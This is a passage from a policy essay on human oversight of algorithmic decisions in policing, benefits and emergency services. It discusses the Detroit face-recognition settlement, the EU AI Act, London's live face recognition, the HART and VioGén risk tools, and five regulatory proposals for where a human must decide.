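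Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective then misled a magistrate by leaving information out of the application for an arrest warrant. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, says in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the city had no policy on face recognition when police used it in his case. The arrest was far from solely automated, since an analyst, a detective, a witness and a magistrate all played a part, but the evidence at every stage came from the same face recognition match.

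A lineup normally helps corroborate a suspicion because the witness's memory is independent of whatever led police to the suspect. It corroborates very little when software has chosen the suspect for looking like the culprit. Suppose one person in a million resembles the culprit in a blurred image closely enough to fool both the software and a witness. A database of ten million people would contain about ten such people, and a witness might pick any one of them out of a lineup.

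Under a settlement in June 2024, Detroit agreed to rules that address this problem directly. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) sets them out:

- Police may not hold a lineup on the basis of a face match alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.
- A match and a lineup identification together are never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document other evidence, and two supervisors must approve the application.
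- The lineup may not use the photo that the search found. Witnesses see one photo at a time, state how confident they are, and may not learn that software suggested anyone.
- Analysts must record the quality of the original image, and how many other photos of the same person were in the database but did not come up as matches.
- If prosecutors charge anyone, police must give them these records, which may then reach the defence.

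The requirement to count the photos a search missed is especially useful. If a database holds four photos of a man and the search finds only one, the other three are a reason to doubt the match, but a detective who sees only the matched photo would not know about them.

The city also had to review every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain a warrant, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Williams received $300,000.

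Detroit had tried weaker rules before the settlement. Under a 2019 policy, a match was "an investigative lead" and not a positive identification, according to the ACLU of Maryland. After Williams's arrest, the police department adopted a policy requiring three independent sign-offs, it told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). Yet in 2023 a woman who was eight months pregnant said police had wrongly charged her, and the police chief announced further changes, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The settlement is stronger because it requires different evidence, while extra signatures do little if everyone who signs is looking at the same match and the same lineup.

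Police will lose some cases under the settlement. A thief may escape arrest if a face on camera is the only evidence, even if the match is right. That is easier to accept for stolen watches than for a murder, but detectives can still use the match as a lead, for example by checking whether the suspect's phone was near the scene.

### The AI Act's rules for police

The EU's AI Act has several rules for police that are more specific than its general duty of human oversight. Two of them contain the word "solely".

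| Subject | What the Act forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting crime | Assessing the risk that someone will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime |
| Live identification in public places | Police use in general | Searches for certain victims, missing people and suspects in listed serious crimes, and use against terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life |
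| Decisions after a match | A decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a live or retrospective match | A decision based on a match and something else |
| Checking a match | Acting on a match unless two competent people have separately confirmed it | Skipping the second check in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where the law considers it disproportionate |

In the rule on predicting crime, "solely" describes what the assessment is based on. A system that labels a man a likely burglar because of his age, address and personality should therefore still break the rule even if an officer signs off on the result. But a police force could argue that the rule no longer applies once the assessment includes one more fact, such as a reported sighting near a burglary. The exception requires facts directly linked to criminal activity, and a court would have to decide how direct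 the link must be.

The word "solely" narrows the AI Act's rule on decisions after a match. Williams was arrested after a match and a lineup, so a police force could argue that the arrest did not rest solely on the match. The Detroit settlement would forbid that arrest, while the AI Act might not. European police would still need enough evidence under their national law, which may be stricter, but the Act itself does not require the additional evidence to be independent of the software.

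The exception to the two-person check makes sense for live alerts, since a suspect may disappear while a second officer studies the images. It is much harder to justify for retrospective searches, when detectives may have days to get a second opinion. The Act allows national laws to exempt both, although an arrest is one of the most serious possible consequences of a match.

For live identification, police also need a national law that permits it and advance approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. These rules have applied since February 2025, as has the ban on decisions based solely on a live match. Legislators postponed the equivalent ban for retrospective matches and the two-person check to December 2027.

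### Live face recognition in Britain

The AI Act does not bind British police. Thirteen forces had used live face recognition by late 2025, according to techUK. In London, the cameras scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and led to 1,010 arrests, or about three for every 10,000 faces (SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition*).

Police have a good case for face recognition. No officer can memorise a watchlist of 18,000 faces, and a correct alert is a better reason to approach someone than a hunch. In the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of the 962 arrests made using the technology in London concerned violence against women and girls, including suspected rape, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). More than 1,000 of the 1,400 people arrested since the force began using it had been charged or cautioned, so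 most of the arrests were not quickly dropped as mistakes. In Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), the force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues that policing will fail if it can't keep up with criminals' use of technology.

Results vary by place. The Croydon pilot led to 173 arrests from more than 470,000 passers-by, and the force plans similar fixed cameras in the West End by the end of 2026 (SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026)). The Home Office says crime in the area was 10.5 percent lower than a year earlier. That is encouraging, but the fall may have other causes, and the figure comes with no comparison to similar areas without cameras. A trial by London's rail police cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology (Liang's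 *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026)).

Oswald and colleagues ask whether the same police time would have achieved more elsewhere. They cite evidence from Britain's equality regulator that face recognition deployments found, on average, 0.06 percent of the people on the watchlist, or six people from a list of 10,000. Counting alerts or arrests isn't enough to judge whether the time was well spent, because six arrests for serious crimes might well justify a day's work, but six reminders to attend court probably would not.

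In April 2026, Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, lost their High Court challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition. The policy allows its use at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Holgate and Farbey held that these limits, together with the rules on watchlists and authorisation, left individual officers too little discretion to act arbitrarily. The policy therefore avoided the faults that made the South Wales policy unlawful in Bridges.

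Rowley called the judgment an important victory for public safety. But the claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or breached equality law, so the judges did not rule on either point. The judges also noticed that some watchlists for different places were exactly the same size, which suggests that officers may have reused a list instead of choosing people likely to be nearby. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned.

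On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate on police use of face recognition. It plans to require independent testing for bias, write a binding code of practice and create a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. The law would also limit face recognition to cases where officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". That limit may be weak in practice, because wanted people could be present almost anywhere in central London.

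Liberty, a human rights organisation, prefers a model like the EU's (Liberty's response to the consultation). William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked in *Home Office Consultation* for independent approval before high-risk uses and for a law that keeps human judgment "authoritative". In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the government's plans but noted that they do not yet explain how officials will measure necessity and proportionality. He had also seen forces use live face recognition in different ways. By mid-November, the government had not put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

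Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, supports the plans partly because a police officer makes the final decision. An officer does decide whether to arrest someone, but if the law protected only that decision, the watchlist and the match threshold would still largely determine whom police stop.

### A tool that erred on purpose

Officers have more time to consider a risk score than a face match, since the person is often already at the police station. In 2016 Durham police, in the north of England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help custody officers decide whom to offer an alternative to prosecution. Its developers trained it on about 104,000 past custody records. The model had 509 decision trees, each of which used factors such as age and previous offences to rate a person's risk of reoffending within two years as high, moderate or low. The most common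 rating across the trees became the model's final rating.

People with a moderate rating could join a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint and avoid prosecution if they completed it. A high rating counted against a person. The developers thought it worse to underestimate a dangerous person than to overestimate a harmless one, so they built the model to overestimate risk more often than it underestimated it.

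The developers' decision to tilt HART's predictions towards caution is defensible, but anyone reviewing those predictions needs to know about it. An officer who took "high" as the model's best guess would have trusted it too much, and some people who could have completed the programme would then have faced prosecution instead. Durham has since stopped using HART.

It is unclear whether the AI Act would have allowed HART. A police force could argue that the arrest was an objective fact linked to a crime, but the arrest concerned an alleged past offence, while HART predicted future ones.

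### A low score that withholds protection

The developers of HART worried most about missing someone dangerous, and Spain's VioGén system shows why. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire, and an algorithm calculates her risk of further attack from the answers. That risk level determines what protection police give her.

Lobna Hemid reported her husband to police in Madrid in 2022. An officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether he had used a weapon, and software rated her risk as low. Police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody, was released the next day and killed her seven weeks later, according to a New York Times investigation quoted in Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024).

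Officers can change the rating but, as the EDPS noted, they keep it 95 percent of the time. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, concludes from this that the decision is being left to an algorithm. But the software calculates the rating from answers the officers supply, so the rating may often match what they already think. This also makes the officer a weak check, because if a frightened woman leaves out an earlier threat, the rating will not reflect it and the officer will not know to correct it.

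Eticas offered the interior ministry a free, confidential audit from 2018 onwards. The ministry did not accept, so Eticas reverse-engineered the system from outside. *Validation and Calibration of the Spanish Police Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment*, a 2019 study of the system's forms, describes how researchers developed and tested them. But according to a copy of a New York Times investigation in the AI Incident Database, the government has not released comprehensive data on how well the system works, and the women the newspaper interviewed rarely knew that an algorithm had played a part.

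Australia's ABC News reports that 274 women in the system have been killed, dozens of whom had been rated at low or no risk. These deaths do not show whether the ratings are better than officers' unaided judgment. If 30 of 100,000 women rated low risk were killed, and ten of 1,000 rated extreme risk, the extreme group's risk would be 33 times as high. The tool would have ranked the women well, yet three-quarters of the deaths would be in the low-risk group. Police protection also distorts the figures, because a high rating looks like a mistake if police guard the woman and nothing happens to her.

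Even if VioGén ranks cases well, a woman with a low rating can be left without protection. Juan José López-Ossorio, a professor who has worked on VioGén, told ABC News that institutions need to respond better to risk that changes over time. Hemid's husband was in custody when she got her rating and free the next day, and a change like that should prompt a new assessment. In 2025 Spain introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, which abolished the lowest rating, "no appreciable risk". A woman who reports violence is therefore never officially classed as being in no danger, but this helps only if a low rating brings real protection.

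British police face a similar problem of scale. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police each deal with tens of thousands of domestic incidents a year and have a tool to help officers grade them. Officers can't give every case as much attention as the most serious ones, so they would have to rank victims even without software, perhaps less consistently.

### Emergency calls

Under the AI Act, software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for police, fire and ambulance crews is also high-risk. Human review of this software can cause harm by delaying help. If a flood brings 1,000 calls at once and staff can answer 200 an hour, the last caller waits five hours. Software that processes all the calls at once could move one about a trapped child to the front of the queue, but not if a person must review every ranking first.

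Copenhagen's emergency service tested a related tool in a randomised trial in 2018 and 2019. The software analysed calls for signs of cardiac arrest, where each minute without treatment lowers the chance of survival, and alerted dispatchers in a random half of the cases it detected. Dispatchers recognised about 93 percent of the cardiac arrests with the alert and about 91 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Fast, sensitive software may therefore save few lives if a person still has to decide whether to trust its alerts.

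Sending an ambulance automatically would avoid waiting for the dispatcher's decision, but more than four in five of the software's alerts in Copenhagen were false, and each needless journey could delay help for someone else. An alert could instead immediately trigger an action that doesn't tie up an ambulance, such as a prompt to ask whether the patient is breathing, while the dispatcher decides whether to send one.

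Moving a call down the queue is more dangerous than moving one up, because the caller may not know it has happened and has nobody to correct the mistake. A service that lets software raise a call's priority immediately could still require a person to speak to the caller before lowering it. During the flood, even that rule has a drawback, because a person confirming that one caller can wait cannot answer another call.

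## Proposals for where the line should be

A rule that lets software raise a caller's priority but never lower it may suit an emergency service, but lawmakers usually want one that also covers bail hearings, benefit payments and police stops. There are five competing proposals for such a rule. Their supporters disagree about which decisions need a person involved, and some doubt that having a person at the end of the process protects anyone.

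### A person takes every significant decision

Canada applies this rule to the two highest levels in its directive on automated decisions, and Italy applies it to judges. The rule is easy to understand and protects people before any harm occurs. Agencies also can't avoid it by buying more accurate software.

Many supporters see the rule as a matter of dignity. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the legal scholar Lee Bygrave's account of European law, in which a machine that makes a significant decision about someone reduces that person to a "data shadow". Tal Zarsky, another legal scholar, has called such thinking "neo-Luddite".

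HMRC could have claimed to follow a rule requiring a person's involvement when it suspended Child Benefit in 2025. Supporters of the rule therefore usually add that the involvement must be meaningful. How well the rule protects people then depends on how "meaningful" is tested.

### Full safeguards wherever the output shapes the result

Under the second proposal, an agency would owe people the same protection whether software makes the decision or strongly influences the official who does. The SCHUFA ruling and the American memorandum on high-impact AI both partly take this approach.

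Fair Trials, a criminal justice watchdog, explains the need for such a rule in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence for Use in Criminal Justice Systems in the EU*. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but sets no standards for a system that is "a primary influencer" of a decision. Most criminal justice tools only assist officials, so the restriction does not cover them.

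Fair Trials wants defendants to be told when a system may have influenced their case, and to get enough information to contest its output. Judges would have to give full reasons specific to the defendant. Developers would calibrate systems to favour release, and judges could easily overrule any output that hurt the defendant. The proposal deliberately favours defendants, and a court that also has to protect victims might not accept that.

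Under this rule, an agency cannot reduce its duties by adding a token reviewer. The drawback is that it must test, disclose and explain every influential tool, even where a competent official would have reached the same result alone.

### Automation by default, with notice and appeal

The UK's 2025 reform broadly follows the third proposal, which lets software decide first and gives the person affected a right to object. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) make the fullest argument for it in *Regulating by Robot*. They favour judging each use on its merits, but see no legal reason to rule out automated decisions in general. Officials make mistakes too, and Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, trace some major tragedies to the limits of human judgment.

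American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by weighing three things: what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and what those safeguards would cost the government. Coglianese and Lehr argue that a program can do well on this test if it makes few mistakes and saves the cost of hearings. The US Supreme Court accepted a process for ending disability benefits in which appeals reversed 3.3 percent of decisions. Courts have objected to error rates of around 50 percent. They have been inconsistent about rates between these two. One court called about 19 percent a "slight" risk, while another treated about 12 percent as high.

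Reversal rates also understate mistakes. If an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and only 30 of those 100 people appeal and win, the reversal rate is 3 percent but the error rate is 10 percent. Coglianese and Lehr suggest a delay between the program's prediction and any loss, so that people can ask for a hearing first. They also want neutral statisticians to examine the program, since few claimants or their lawyers could do this themselves. The British reform has neither feature, so it protects people less than the strongest version of the proposal would.

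Even with a delay, the person affected has to start the challenge, and someone has to review the decision well. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that European law gives people a right to human intervention without guidance on how to judge its quality. Governments are nevertheless moving in this direction. Mark and Morison's *Governing AI Decision-Making* (2025) finds that the United States, the EU and China have all been loosening their approach to regulation since 2024.

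### Proof before use

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without precisely defining it. Green argues that all three approaches fail because people are bad at judging when software is wrong. The promise of oversight then makes a flawed tool look safe and shifts blame for its mistakes to junior staff.

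After Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit, the companies behind the face recognition system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation. Green notes that the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. On Green's account, the people who chose to buy and use the system were most responsible.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, in two stages. It would first have to justify the tool in writing:

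- It must show that the use does not cross a "red line", such as a violation of fundamental rights.
- It must assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. Software can take most decisions if the tool is trustworthy and the need for discretion is low. If the tool is untrustworthy and the need is high, people should decide alone. In mixed cases people should also decide alone, unless research shows that the tool improves their decisions.
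- If people and software are to work together, it must test the combination, first on lay people and then on practitioners, and keep monitoring it after launch.

The agency would then publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before using surveillance technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) similarly urges American states to ask whether to use AI at all before working out how to use it.

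Green overstates the evidence by calling people unable to oversee algorithms. A minority of the judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study improved on the tool, and Green cites research in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania caught many of an algorithm's errors. But the proposal depends only on the weaker claim that nobody should assume human review works until someone has tested it. Enforcement may be a bigger problem, since a Dutch public register lists only 5 percent of reported AI systems, according to Mark and Morison.

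### Bans, whatever the oversight

Fair Trials' *Automating Injustice* (2021) calls for a ban on systems that predict crime, profile people or assess their risk in policing and criminal justice, and rejects safeguards as an alternative. It argues that these systems exist to undermine the presumption of innocence, because they mark people as likely criminals before anyone has proved anything.

The watchdog's other main argument is that crime records show whom the police caught, not everyone who offended. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom use illegal drugs. Police patrol one district more heavily and arrest 20 people there and 10 in the other. A model trained on these arrests would rate residents of the heavily patrolled district as twice as risky. A reviewer checking individual scores would find nothing wrong, because each score correctly predicts the chance of arrest.

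In 2022, 45 civil society organisations asked the EU for a similar ban on predictive and profiling AI (Pingen, 2022). Two European Parliament committees later backed a ban on predictions about individuals but not about places, according to Fair Trials' *European Parliament committees support ban on predictive policing and criminal justice AI*. The ban in the final AI Act is much narrower.

If bail scores were banned, judges who must consider the risk of flight would have to estimate it unaided, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic study did that worse than the tool. Supporters of a ban have to accept the extra mistakes or argue that no one should be jailed on the basis of a prediction.

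### What each rule expects the person to do

Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for a human in the loop. The person may correct mistakes, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons, show respect for whoever is affected, or take responsibility for the result. The person may also show that someone has acted on the risk, slow the system down, preserve a job, or help others use the software.

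These roles require different powers. Someone who corrects mistakes must be able to change the result, while someone who only explains a decision needs only to understand it. Someone who is there to take the blame needs no power. A law that requires "human oversight" without naming a role lets the agency choose the least demanding one.

The five rules also assume different roles for people. Those who want a human to decide every case mostly want respect and reasons. Automation with appeal relies on a person to correct mistakes afterwards, and Green wants proof that people can do this. The influence rule depends less on the reviewer, because many of its safeguards apply to the system. Fair Trials holds that no human role would make crime prediction acceptable.

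Michigan used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that 93 percent of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Someone who favours human decisions can still point to the much lower error rate, and Green could reply that no agency should use a process that gets 44 percent of its accusations wrong. Michigan settled a lawsuit by promising that a person would decide every fraud finding, which doesn't by itself fix the program.

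### The rules applied to the three cases

The table applies each rule to New Jersey's bail score, HMRC's Child Benefit match and London's live face recognition.

| Rule | Bail score | Fraud flag | Face-match alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides | Allowed if the judge really decides | Allowed if an officer judges the claim before payment stops | Allowed if an officer really decides on the stop as well as the arrest |
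| Safeguards follow influence | Full safeguards if scores shift decisions | Full safeguards | Full safeguards for the stop, and for the arrest if the match shapes it |
| Automation with appeal | Poor fit, because the defendant waits in jail | Allowed with few errors, notice and time to object | Poor fit, because the stop is over before any appeal |
| Proof before use | Allowed only if trials show better decisions | Not allowed until the match is reliable or review demonstrably works | Banned, on Green's view of police face recognition |
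| Ban on crime prediction | Banned | Usually outside the ban | Outside the ban, because it identifies people |

HMRC's match, as used in August 2025, does badly under almost every rule. Most of the people who lost their payments were eligible, a higher error rate than those American courts have called a substantial risk. So even Coglianese and Lehr, who welcome automation, would have reason to reject the system. The March 2026 changes bring it much closer to their model, but someone who wants a human to decide would still object if a claim could end just because the claimant didn't reply.

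People who accept the same evidence can disagree about the bail score. By Green's standard, the lack of a clear improvement in Dane County is a reason for the court to stop using the score. But someone who cares mainly about accuracy could conclude from the mid-Atlantic study that the tool should have more power.

The results for face matching are less expected. Fair Trials' proposed ban on prediction doesn't cover it, while Green, who otherwise asks for evidence, would ban police use outright as a threat to civil liberties. Crootof and colleagues suggest that an officer might catch wrong matches or usefully slow surveillance down, but probably wouldn't ease fears about how much power the technology gives the police, which remain even when a match is correct.

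### What would change people's minds

An agency could test whether human review works at volume by running the planted test cases from the fraud-flag specification for several months, with normal staffing and targets. If officers caught most of the wrong flags and rejected few of the right ones, Green would have to accept human review of that system. If officers still missed most of the wrong flags with full files and ten minutes per case, anyone who relies on reviewers to correct mistakes should give up on that safeguard. Failure would not necessarily be the officers' fault. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and that British and EU law risks making the reviewer a scapegoat.

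**Whether a decision needs a human to be legitimate.** In a study that Crootof and colleagues cite, people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, but the source of the data affected their judgment far more. They objected to data that a third party had compiled for other purposes. A government that wants public trust might therefore gain more from collecting its own evidence than from adding a human reviewer.

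Someone who believes that automated decisions violate dignity has no reason to change their mind because of a poll. A better test would be to offer claimants a real choice between a person and software, with the same waiting time and right of appeal. If most chose the software, it would be harder to argue that it treats them with disrespect. A constitutional ruling that a person must make the first decision would block automation by default, however few mistakes the software made. France's constitutional court has so far required a person only on appeal.

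An agency can measure a score's influence by randomly withholding it, as in Dane County, but only once it has a system. The average can also hide differences between judges, such as one who always follows the score and another who ignores it. If results varied widely between offices, supporters of the influence rule should sort systems by purpose instead, but stable results would mean critics could no longer call the rule unworkable. A ruling on how much reliance counts as "draws strongly" would help both sides.

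Measuring influence would also expose the contradiction in the Loomis judgment, since, as Green argues, a score that never changes a sentence is useless.

An agency loses money if it delays stopping benefit payments, but stopping them at once deprives eligible families of money they are owed. The choice should depend partly on how much the agency later recovers and how many families fall into debt. The US Supreme Court has set different requirements for different benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it required an in-person hearing before officials ended welfare payments, but in 1976 it allowed them to end disability benefits after a paper review. Coglianese and Lehr concede that *Goldberg* may still prevent agencies from relying on machine learning to end welfare payments.

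Green's approval process causes a different kind of delay. If a good tool would keep harmless defendants out of jail, some of them will be jailed each month that the council spends considering it. Those defendants are unlikely to know about the tool, so the council will hear mostly from people who fear it.

### How stronger models change each rule

Requiring a person to decide does more harm as models improve. If a program wrongly refuses 2 claims in 100 and an official wrongly refuses 6, then under the rule 4 more eligible people in every 100 lose their payment. People who value dignity may still support the rule, but they can no longer defend it as a way to reduce mistakes. Green points out that judging a prediction can be harder than making one, so having a person check the program instead is not an easy solution.

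The influence rule will cover far more decisions, because officials will have good reason to follow an accurate tool, and a language model that summarises every file may shape every result. If all of these decisions need full safeguards, agencies will either stop using harmless tools or provide the safeguards badly. Supporters of the rule could propose scaling the safeguards to the potential harm, as Canada does.

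Stronger models most help the case for automation with appeal, because that case depends heavily on low error rates. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) suggests that responsible automation could serve expertise and democratic accountability better than current practice. But stronger models may also replace the person who hears the appeal, on whom this rule relies. In 2017, Coglianese and Lehr treated hearings run by machines as a remote possibility. Current language models can read a claimant's evidence and generate questions about it, so an agency with a backlog will be tempted to automate the appeal as well.

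The evidence that Green's proposal requires may go out of date before the agency can use it. A trial of officers working with one model is weak evidence of how they will handle its successor, which may make fewer but more convincing mistakes. Green also assumes that algorithms follow fixed rules and so suit decisions that need little discretion, but this is less true of language models.

Better models weaken the case for a ban less than the case for any other proposed limit. A more capable model trained on arrest records will predict arrests more accurately, but it still can't show how many people in lightly patrolled districts offended without being caught. More accurate face recognition would prevent mistaken stops like Shaun Thompson's, but it would also make it easier for the police to track everyone else.
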